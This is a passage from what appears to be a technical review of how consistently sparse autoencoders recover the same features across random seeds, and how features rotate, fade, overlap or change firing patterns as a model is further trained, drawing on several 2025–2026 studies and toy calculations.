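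Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.95 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.90 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70, so the Hungarian algorithm chooses the second pairing. This difference seldom matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm matched almost exactly the same latents.

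The similarity threshold affects the count more. Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so few pairs pass by chance. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which means only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. A stricter threshold lowers every count. Some studies instead report the average similarity of matched pairs, which isn't comparable with the share of pairs above a threshold.

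Cosine similarity can also mislead when activations lie far from zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters. The average similarity between cluster centres was 0.36, but fell to 0.002 after subtracting the mean activation. Decoder directions that stay near such centres will look similar regardless of what they represent.

The alternative is to run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate the activations of their latents, which compares their firing patterns. The two methods can disagree. Take three decoder directions in a plane, $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activation $(2,1)$ equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3$. Both sums are exact and use two latents, so two SAEs could have identical decoders and still fire different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson,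 Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries a second, equally accurate encoder with a different firing pattern always exists. It also shows that firing patterns become nearly unique if the latents that the data activate have directions close enough to orthogonal.

### Estimates from 30% to 80%

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; first posted in 2025) gives the best-known estimate. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity above 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two of 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

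Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on Pythia-160M with nine seeds, and about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. Overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between dictionaries, because absorption gets weaker as more latents are active, while overlap falls.

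Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, had an average matched similarity of 0.80. They picked the settings that gave the most agreement for each type of dictionary, so 0.80 is closer to what a careful researcher can achieve than to what a typical dictionary gives. Similarity averaged 0.51 for the latents that fired least often and 0.96 for those that fired most often. When they asked a language model to compare the explanations of matched latents on a scale of 1 to 10, the pairs with the highest similarity scored 8.3 and those with the lowest scored 1.7. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a much lower average similarity, about 0.35, on networks trained to solve physics equations.

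Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK dictionaries did, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung mention that the studies' different numbers of dead latents (latents that never fire) might explain the disagreement. A dead latent gets no useful training, so there is no reason to expect it to match a latent from another run.

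### Unstable latents and reproducible subspaces

Comparing two seeds shows how many latents match, but measuring how reliably each one reappears takes more runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs (52% of latents did) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (10% did).

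Dictionaries with an L1 penalty did much better on this measure, with 81% stable and 0.3% unstable at a similar level of sparsity. But they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionaries.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To account for this, Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable group fired more in total, but removing it damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

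Stable latents were also easier to interpret. They had 4.5 times as many perfect scores on an automatic test of explanations, but there were about five times as many stable latents overall, so this comparison is informative only if the two samples were the same size. The two groups also had different kinds of explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of explanations for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

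Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, many pairs of directions span that plane, and each run may learn different ones. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane itself was partly reproducible.

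In GPT-2, the unstable directions span effectively 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620. The main directions of the unstable subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. This fits the explanation, but the subspace has far more dimensions than a plane, and even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

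One control experiment suggests that stability depends on what the model has learned. The share of stable latents fell sharply when dictionaries were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although many latents still received high interpretability scores.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use a single run to predict which latents are stable. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

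| Active latents per token ($k$) | Stable latents | Latents that fired often enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

At $k = 256$, 69% of latents never fired. These dead latents explain only part of the collapse, because just 16% or so of the latents that did fire were stable.

The 64% figure uses a looser definition of stability than the 52% figure for GPT-2, so the two are not directly comparable. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of matching in two given runs, so Lim and colleagues would often count it as stable, while Gerasimov and colleagues never would.

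Lim and colleagues gave a simple classifier six statistics about each latent to predict whether it was stable. At $k = 64$, after leaving out latents that matched in only one of the other runs, the classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave 61%. The best single statistic, at 82%, was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

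Crowded latents were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had assumed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. Matching by decoder direction could pair a crowded latent with a neighbour of its true counterpart, but matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Decoder directions and firing patterns therefore agreed, at least here.

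This result can be consistent with the idea that unstable latents share a lower-dimensional subspace, because several hundred dimensions leave enough room for directions that are far apart. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that attract latents in every run, but they haven't tested this.

A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one fitted there directly. It transferred less well across training time, and its accuracy by the same measure fell to 70% when it was fitted after 50 million tokens and applied after a billion. A researcher who wants to predict stability should therefore fit and apply the classifier on dictionaries with similar amounts of training.

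### More data and shared starting points

More training data increases the overlap between dictionaries but doesn't make it complete. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early on, and scores on many other tests barely improved with more data, but the share of latents that matched the reference kept rising. On Gemma-2-2B, by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, it rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a variant of TopK, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for dictionaries with ReLU.

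At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of the TopK variant's latents, but most of these pairs were not similar enough to pass the threshold. A latent can therefore have a recognisable counterpart long before the two directions are closely aligned.

These percentages don't measure the effect of the seed, since the dictionaries were trained on different amounts of data. They may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

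In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data leads to the same dictionary only under further conditions, including that the loss has a single best solution and that training finds it.

Brzozowski and Chung show that starting runs from the same decoder directions can make the resulting dictionaries much more similar. They re-examined archetypal SAEs, whose decoder directions have to stay close to weighted averages of typical activations. The original paper had reported unusually consistent dictionaries, but the runs it compared all began with identical decoder directions. On Pythia-160M, the average distance between matched latents (one minus their similarity) was 0.17 for archetypal SAEs, 0.20 for ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts, and 0.11 for ordinary dictionaries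 given the shared start. When both types started from random directions, the ordinary dictionaries converged faster.

The same thing can happen when researchers compare checkpoints. If they start the later checkpoint's dictionary from the weights of the earlier checkpoint's dictionary, many latents will match because they haven't moved far. A fair baseline would be to continue training the earlier dictionary on the earlier checkpoint for just as long and measure how much it changes. Dictionaries in public collections may also match partly because they share a starting point. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

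Most of these studies also used the same data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues think this makes dictionaries easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower than the published figures.

### Random directions pass many of the same tests

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that standard evaluations can show which dictionaries are good if their latents depend on the seed. They trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B in which every decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This is the control experiment from the survey by Shi and colleagues.

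The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On a test of editing facts in the model's output, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Freezing the decoder completely lowered the editing score to around 0.6, although in one setting the concept score still matched that of a fully trained dictionary. Two dictionaries with frozen decoders and different seeds would share practically no latents, so a good score on these tests is little evidence that repeating the training would produce the same latents.

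Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also leaves many decoder directions near their starting values, while the encoder learns to select well among them. That would explain much of the dependence on the seed, but not all of it, because Brzozowski and Chung observed that dictionaries with unrelated starting values move closer together during training. Their dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, though, compared with 73,728 for Korznikov and colleagues. Since overlap falls with width, they could both be right.

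### Retraining the model itself

All these experiments kept the language model fixed. Retraining the model from another seed is a different test, because the new model may itself have different features. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran this test on attention heads, without dictionaries. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. They trained each configuration with up to eight layers 50 times, and each one the size of GPT-2 small five times.

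For each head, they recorded the attention weights from each token to the tokens before it, on a fixed set of 100 prompts. They then used cosine similarity to find the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of each retrained model, and averaged the similarity scores. In an eight-layer model, the average was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in similarity there was larger in deeper models.

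A score of 0.70 here doesn't mean the same as a decoder similarity of 0.70. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern there, and this raises every score when prompts are short. Bali and colleagues found that the scores fell sharply as prompts got longer.

Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay, made attention heads more stable between training runs in the models with eight and twelve layers, and usually left prediction error almost unchanged. The gain in stability was small in shallower models, except those without MLPs. Layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable, and AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller. These results support the idea that growing weights cause some of the variation between runs. Two training recipes can therefore produce equally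 good models that differ in how well a head's label still applies after retraining.

The residual stream looked more stable than the attention heads. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's stability with a method that ignores rotations, so part of the difference may come from the method. As with capacity, a high score doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one run will work on another.

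Unlike a retrained model, a later checkpoint develops from the earlier one's weights, so variation between model seeds doesn't predict how much a head will change if training continues.

### An underdetermined dictionary, or no unique list

Dictionaries of a fixed model may disagree because the model has a definite list of features but training a dictionary isn't enough to determine it. It's also possible that no such list exists, and each dictionary is one of many valid descriptions.

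In synthetic data, where the true features are known, a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features that occurred at widely varying frequencies. Four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Song and colleagues found that even good recovery doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. With 160 latents for 80 true features, their dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently.

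Changing the dictionary method can also raise agreement without any change to the model. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties each latent's encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction and reports better agreement across seeds for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries. So at least some of the disagreement must come from the dictionary.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that the dictionary is unique if reconstruction is perfect, the data are sufficiently varied, and no two different sparse codes produce the same activation. The three directions in the plane violate the last condition. The data requirement is also hard to meet. With 16 latents and three active at a time, the theorem's set contains 940,800 examples, far more than the 50,000 in their synthetic experiment, although TopK still worked well there. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible,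 but not whether a dictionary for a real language model has reached one.

The case for the second reading rests on features that aren't single directions, such as the curved arrangements of days and temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues found. Many sets of latents can cover such a curve equally well, so when comparing dictionaries we should look for the same curve rather than the same latents. Paulo and Belrose go further and regard dictionaries in general as useful ways of dividing up activation space rather than as a universal list of features.

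I think the evidence for the first reading is stronger, since the synthetic failures and the effect of better training methods both support it directly. But both readings could be true of different parts of one model. An intervention could help show which one applies to a given unstable subspace. If the model's later layers respond to particular directions within the subspace, those directions are candidates for features that the dictionary failed to find. If every rotation of those directions works equally well, the subspace is the better unit.

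A latent can be stable across seeds and still have the wrong label. The loss can favor absorption in every run, so two dictionaries may both contain a latent labeled "words starting with S" that doesn't activate on "short".

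## The ways a feature can change under further training

Unlike repeating a dictionary's training, further training changes the model itself. Researchers use "drift" for several such changes, which affect an interpretation in different ways. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) distinguish these changes in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability on one task while learning another, but most of their terms apply to any further training.

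### Rotation and length

The length of a feature's vector $w_i$ sets how strongly the feature appears in the activations. Training can rotate the vector, change its length, or do both. Either change can alter the feature's capacity, the share of a dimension that it has to itself.

Rotation lowers a feature's capacity when its vector turns towards another feature's vector, because the two then overlap more. Two features at right angles have a capacity of 1 each. If their vectors have equal length and one rotates until they are 60° apart, the cosine between them is $\tfrac12$ and the capacity of both features, including the one that did not move, falls to $1/(1+\tfrac14) = 0.8$.

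Masip and colleagues use the term "fading" for a loss of length in a feature's vector. Fading lowers the feature's capacity only if the feature already overlaps with others. In the 60° example, halving the length of one vector lowers its capacity from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the other's to 0.94. So a feature can also lose capacity because the vector of an overlapping feature has grown longer.

Even when capacity stays the same, later layers may go on reading the old direction, a problem called readout misalignment. Suppose that a later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector $r$, the reader. Shi and colleagues split the result into signal and cross-talk:

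$$r \cdot h = (r \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (r \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

If $r$ and $w_i$ start as the same vector of length 1, and $w_i$ then rotates by an angle $\theta$, the signal falls to $\cos\theta$ times its old value. A 30° rotation leaves 0.87 of the signal, and a 60° rotation leaves half. If the length of $w_i$ also changes by a factor $\alpha$, the signal becomes $\alpha\cos\theta$ times its old value.

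When a feature rotates, cross-talk can harm a fixed reader more than the loss of signal does. If two features at right angles rotate together by 30° in their plane, both keep a capacity of 1, but the fixed reader of the first loses 13% of its signal and picks up half of the second feature's. If the first feature had rotated by 30° into an unused dimension instead, the reader would have lost the same 13% but gained no cross-talk.

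### What a refitted reader can recover

Refitting the reader repairs misalignment. It can also separate overlapping features, so Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers can't recover from a loss of capacity is too strong for overlap. For example, $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ are 60° apart, and both features have a capacity of 0.8. The reader $(1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ still gives exactly 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second. It is about 1.15 times as long as the reader for an isolated feature, so it amplifies noise by about 15%. For vectors 10° apart, it would have to be 5.8 times as long.

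The cosine rule doesn't hold for a reader like this, because the reader points 30° away from the feature it reads. The reading falls by 42% if $w_1$ rotates 30° towards $w_2$, and rises by 15% if $w_1$ rotates 30° the other way.

Some losses are permanent. If a vector's length reaches zero, no reader can recover the feature from that layer, and if two vectors merge, no reader can tell their features apart. When features outnumber dimensions, linear readers also face a limit that refitting can't remove. According to a bound from Shi and colleagues, the best linear readers of 80 independent features with equal variance in 20 dimensions leave at least three quarters of the total variance unexplained. A nonlinear reader may do better if the features are sparse, so a feature may still be present even if a refitted linear probe fails to recover it.

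Researchers who train networks on tasks in sequence test for permanent loss by fitting a new linear classifier to the network's activations. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a drop in accuracy shallow forgetting if the new classifier restores the accuracy, and deep forgetting if it doesn't. Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, prevented deep forgetting in their image classifiers with only a few examples, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that drops in language models' performance also often reflect lost alignment with the task rather than lost knowledge.

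*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes two ways probes can fail as a model changes. In the first, probes for a model that was still training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. Fitting a linear map with a constant shift between the old and new activations, without any labels, restored the probes' accuracy in every case. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the activations had also stretched or sheared. In another experiment, Dingeto trained the model to move its activations closer to a lossy reconstruction of them. Even newly fitted probes then failed, although the model predicted text as well as before.

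Later layers can also adapt as the features change. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks with replay. Its accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher, but its activity on the same test inputs correlated at only 0.59 between checkpoints 17 tasks apart, and the time courses of individual units correlated at about 0.43. Stable performance is therefore poor evidence that an old probe still works. In an image classifier, a penalty that held the first task's representation in place reduced drift but made the network worse at learning new tasks.

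### Which features a new task moves

To work out which features move, Masip and colleagues analyse a feature-reader model. It encodes known features as $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$, and a reader turns the activation into a prediction $\hat y = r \cdot h$. After training on task A, the model trains on task B with a new reader, using gradient descent on the squared error. On average, one step changes feature $i$'s vector by

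$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \gamma_j S_{ij}\Big)\, r .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_i = E[y f_i]$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the target $y$, $\gamma_j = r \cdot w_j$ is how strongly the reader relies on feature $j$, and $S_{ij} = E[f_i f_j]$ measures how much features $i$ and $j$ occur together. Since $\sum_j \gamma_j f_j$ is the prediction $\hat y$, the bracket equals $E[(y - \hat y) f_i]$, the average of the remaining error times the feature's strength. Each feature vector moves along the reader's direction, forwards if the prediction is too low when the feature is present and backwards if it is too high. At the same time, the reader moves along the sum of the feature vectors, each weighted by its bracket.

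In the best case, the two tasks share no features. Task A's features are then zero throughout task B, so their vectors don't move and the old readers still work.

The worst case in the theory is a feature that occurs in both tasks but predicts opposite outcomes in them. A feature that predicts nothing in the new task is also at risk, because it causes errors whenever the new reader responds to it, and nothing in the new task preserves it. Suppose such a feature always occurs alone with a target of zero, and that its vector and the new reader both have length 1 and are 60° apart. If we hold the reader fixed, training removes the vector's component along the reader. This rotates the vector by 30° and shortens it to 0.87, so a task A reader along the old direction receives $0.87 \times \cos 30^\circ \approx 0.75$ of the original signal.

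A refitted reader could still recover this feature. But if the new task has four readers at right angles to one another, each at 60° to the feature's vector, training removes the vector completely. In a layer with $m$ dimensions, $p$ readers can leave as few as $m-p$ dimensions where an active but uninformative feature is safe.

The old readers can add to the pressure on features to change if they stay in use. When one classifier covers both old and new classes, every new example has a target of zero for the old classes, which pushes the active features away from the old readers. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this push is proportional to the probability the model gives the old class, so it becomes negligible once the model is confident about the new examples.

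Weight decay shrinks every vector whether or not its feature occurs, so it removes the protection of the best case. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector's length by 0.9999, so the length halves in about 6,900 steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the same exponential decay for the average representation of an old class once training on the new classes has settled. They also find that weight decay limits the growth of the new classes' representations, which helps keep old classes distinguishable. A rescaled reader can still recover the feature until the vector becomes too small to distinguish from noise.

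Adding layers also weakens the protection of inactive features. In the one-layer model, each feature has its own column of weights. In deeper models, features share the later weight matrices, so an update for an active feature can also move an inactive one. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is more likely than rotation in deeper models, because a change in any single layer can shrink a feature's vector.

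### Forgetting in the toy model

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five sequential tasks with five readers each. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs. They scored forgetting from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss) and averaged the scores over earlier tasks and five seeds.

When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the features predicted opposite things in different tasks, 0.36 if they were uninformative in the new task, and 0.21 if they predicted the same things. Masip and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that moderately similar tasks interfere most, though 0.36 is only slightly above 0.33. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-Based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* presents a theory at the level of whole tasks, which relates forgetting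 to the angle between the tasks' signal vectors. According to Masip and colleagues, this theory implies that opposed tasks should interfere most.

The loss of 0.21 occurred even though the features kept the same use, because their vectors had grown by more than 40% and made the old readers' outputs too large. Refitted readers lost almost nothing. When tasks shared half their features and the shared features were uninformative, forgetting was 0.26 with the old readers and 0.12 with refitted ones, so misalignment accounted for roughly half of the loss.

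In the opposed case, refitted readers still lost 0.16 even though the features' capacities and lengths had increased. Masip and colleagues suggest that a task that adds one feature and subtracts another becomes unrecoverable if the dot product of their vectors turns positive. With only two features, the task can still be recovered. For the vectors at 60°, the reader $(1, -\sqrt3)$ gives 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. But this reader has length 2, and in a crowded layer a longer reader tends to pick up more of the other features. Capacity depends on the squares of the overlaps, not their signs, so it can rise while a particular combination of features becomes harder to read.

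Adding readers increased overlap and fading when the tasks shared features, but had no effect otherwise. Adding linear layers reduced the capacity of shared features to almost nothing. It also caused some forgetting between tasks with no features in common, apparently because the feature vectors grew and the old readers were still fitted to their earlier scale.

### A vision transformer on sequential CIFAR-10

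Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to look for the same changes in a network whose features are unknown. They trained a small vision transformer, which processes image patches as tokens, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The transformer had six layers and activations of 128 numbers. It learned two classes at a time over five tasks, with a separate output layer for each task. For each of four seeds, they trained one crosscoder on activations from the checkpoints of all five tasks. Each crosscoder had 192 latents, six of them active at once. For each task, they followed the five latents that best predicted its classes and that the output layer relied on most.

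Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The overlap between decoder vectors changed little, but the vectors grew longer while the network trained on a task and shrank afterwards. The latents stayed active on images from later tasks while their relation to the correct answer changed, as in the theory's worst case. Some latents appeared to respond to backgrounds such as grass or asphalt.

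Masip and colleagues then built new output layers from the latents' current decoder directions, weighted by each latent's original importance. This should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the only problem. It did for the first task, which shares features with the second, but helped only marginally with the others, so the researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

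Fading alone is an incomplete explanation, because if all of a task's vectors shrank equally and nothing else interfered, the choice between two classes would stay the same, apart from the effect of any constant term in the output layer. The shrinkage probably mattered because other features had grown, or else the five latents missed part of what the original output layer used. A linear probe trained on the activations could help distinguish these explanations, since it doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

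When one output layer covered all ten classes, lengths fell less sharply and overlap increased more than with separate output layers. Earlier layers gained capacity when the output layers were separate. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that deeper layers were disproportionately responsible for forgetting. That fits the losses in the last layer but doesn't predict gains in the earlier ones. Masip and colleagues regard their results as preliminary and haven't tested how much the results vary between crosscoders trained on the same checkpoints.

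### Whether overlapping features are forgotten more

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, asked whether overlap makes a feature more likely to fade. They generated inputs from known features, trained a network on a sequence of tasks with replay, and used different features for each task. In two of their setups, a three-layer encoder compressed 50 features into 9 or 5 dimensions. They found each feature's vector by giving the network an input that contained only that feature, and measured its strength $R$ and overlap $S$:

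$$R_i = \lVert w_i \rVert, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \Big(w_j \cdot \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}\Big)^2 .$$

They then fitted an equation for the rate of change of $R$ in terms of $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared. The method starts with every polynomial term up to degree 10 (286 terms for three variables) and keeps only a few.

Weak features with a lot of overlap lost strength fastest. For strong features, overlap made little difference or was associated with slightly better retention. This agrees with the idea that features compete for capacity, because the features that faded fastest had low capacity. A feature's capacity can be written as $C_i = R_i^2/(R_i^2 + S_i)$, where $R_i$ is its strength and $S_i$ is its overlap. With an overlap of 3, a feature of strength 1 has a capacity of 0.25, and one of strength 2 has 0.57.

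The fitted coefficients varied between runs, although Wasilewski and colleagues report that the signs of the main effects were stable. The equation also describes an association, since they didn't change a feature's overlap while holding its strength fixed. They measure retention only by length, so a feature that rotated by 90° at constant length would count as fully retained, as would the features in the toy model that grew by 40% while the old readers' performance fell.

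Tasks with separate features still affected one another here, unlike in the one-layer feature-reader model. A likely reason is that features in the deeper encoder share weights.

### A firing pattern can change while the direction stays

The geometry so far takes the strengths $f_i$ as given, but earlier layers compute them, so further training can change which inputs activate a feature without moving its vector $w_i$. For example, a feature for plural nouns might start to fire on "team" as well. Its vector and its effect on later layers could stay the same, but the label "plural noun" would no longer be accurate.

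When a feature starts to fire on fewer inputs, it can look in a crosscoder as if it has faded, because each latent has one activation per input, shared by all checkpoints. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on 100 inputs at an early checkpoint, and on only 50 of them later. If a single latent represents it and still fires on all 100, the decoder vector that minimises squared error at the later checkpoint is half as long as before, even though the feature's vector hasn't changed. This could explain some of the fading in the vision transformer.

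Frozen dictionaries have the opposite problem, because a change in a feature's direction can look like a change in when it fires. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 1B and compared its activations on the same text before and after. In layer 22, after training on a reasoning task, the average cosine similarity was 0.960 for the activations but only 0.557 for the latents of a frozen SAE. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16°, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length, which can be enough to switch latents on or off. The model's activations did change, but the SAE result alone can't show whether the model's features fired on different inputs or rotated relative to the encoder.

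*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of latents. This narrows the search for changed features but doesn't show whether a feature has rotated or its firing pattern has changed. One way to tell is to fit a new probe for the feature at each checkpoint, then compare the probes' directions and their outputs on the same inputs. If the outputs match but the direction differs, the feature has rotated. If the direction is the same but the outputs differ, its firing pattern has changed.

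### Which claims each change threatens

These changes threaten different parts of an interpretation:

| Change in the model | Claims at risk |
|---|---|
| The feature rotates and later layers adapt | Which direction carries the property, and what a neuron or frozen latent fires on |
| The feature rotates and later layers don't adapt | The same claims, and what the feature causes |
| The feature fades or grows | What the feature causes, and any label that depends on a fixed threshold |
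| Overlap increases | What a neuron or fixed probe responds to, and whether an intervention affects only one property |
| The firing pattern changes | What the feature fires on, and its effect on the inputs where its activation changed |

Rotation can make a neuron's label wrong because a neuron corresponds to a fixed axis. When a feature rotates away from that axis, the neuron responds to it less, even if the feature still fires on the same inputs.

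None of the changes in the table necessarily invalidates a claim about the network's algorithm. If a feature rotates and all the weights that read it in later layers rotate with it, the network can carry out the same steps along new directions. The algorithm can also change while the feature's direction, length and firing pattern stay the same, because later layers can start using the feature for something else. Testing a claim about the algorithm therefore requires intervening on the later checkpoint.

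## Features followed through pretraining

Researchers must match latents between pretraining checkpoints before they can say that a feature rotated, faded or began firing on different inputs. They have done this in several ways, each of which can show changes that didn't happen or miss ones that did.

### Linking latents across checkpoints

The most direct method is to train a separate SAE at every checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) matched latents by correlating their firing patterns, then joined the matches into chains. This method assumes that a feature fires on much the same text at neighbouring checkpoints, and it treats every failed match as a change in the model. But the seed experiments showed that matches often fail even when the model hasn't changed, and these failures accumulate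 along a chain. If each new dictionary had an 80% chance of containing a given latent, an unchanged feature would be matched in five comparisons in a row only 33% of the time, and in the remaining cases the model would appear to have dropped it.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which instead starts each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each latent keeps its index, and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The method assumes that activations change gradually. If the gradient's norm is at most $G$, and moving the weights by a distance $d$ moves an activation by at most $Ld$, then one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the activation by at most $\eta L G$. But most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints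 is 1,000 times larger.

SAE-Track tends to make features look more continuous than they are, because a shared starting point makes dictionaries more alike, as Brzozowski and Chung found. If the model drops a feature, the latent that tracked it can also move to a different feature while keeping the same index, so a replacement looks like a change of meaning. Xu and colleagues compared SAE-Track with conventionally trained SAEs and concluded that the convergence they observed comes from the model.

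A crosscoder's latents keep the same index at every checkpoint, but it assumes that a feature always fires on the same inputs, so a feature that starts firing on different inputs can look as if it is fading. A crosscoder can also split one feature into several over time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found three latents that all fire on long repetitive passages, each during a different stretch of training. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one latent of this kind, but larger dictionaries used more of them in total. The model had probably refined a single feature, which the crosscoder showed as several features appearing and disappearing.

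The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a claim that many features die out during training can depend almost entirely on a few checkpoints close to the random start. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to some of the weights of Pythia-1B instead of its activations. In their main dictionary, 24% of the latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

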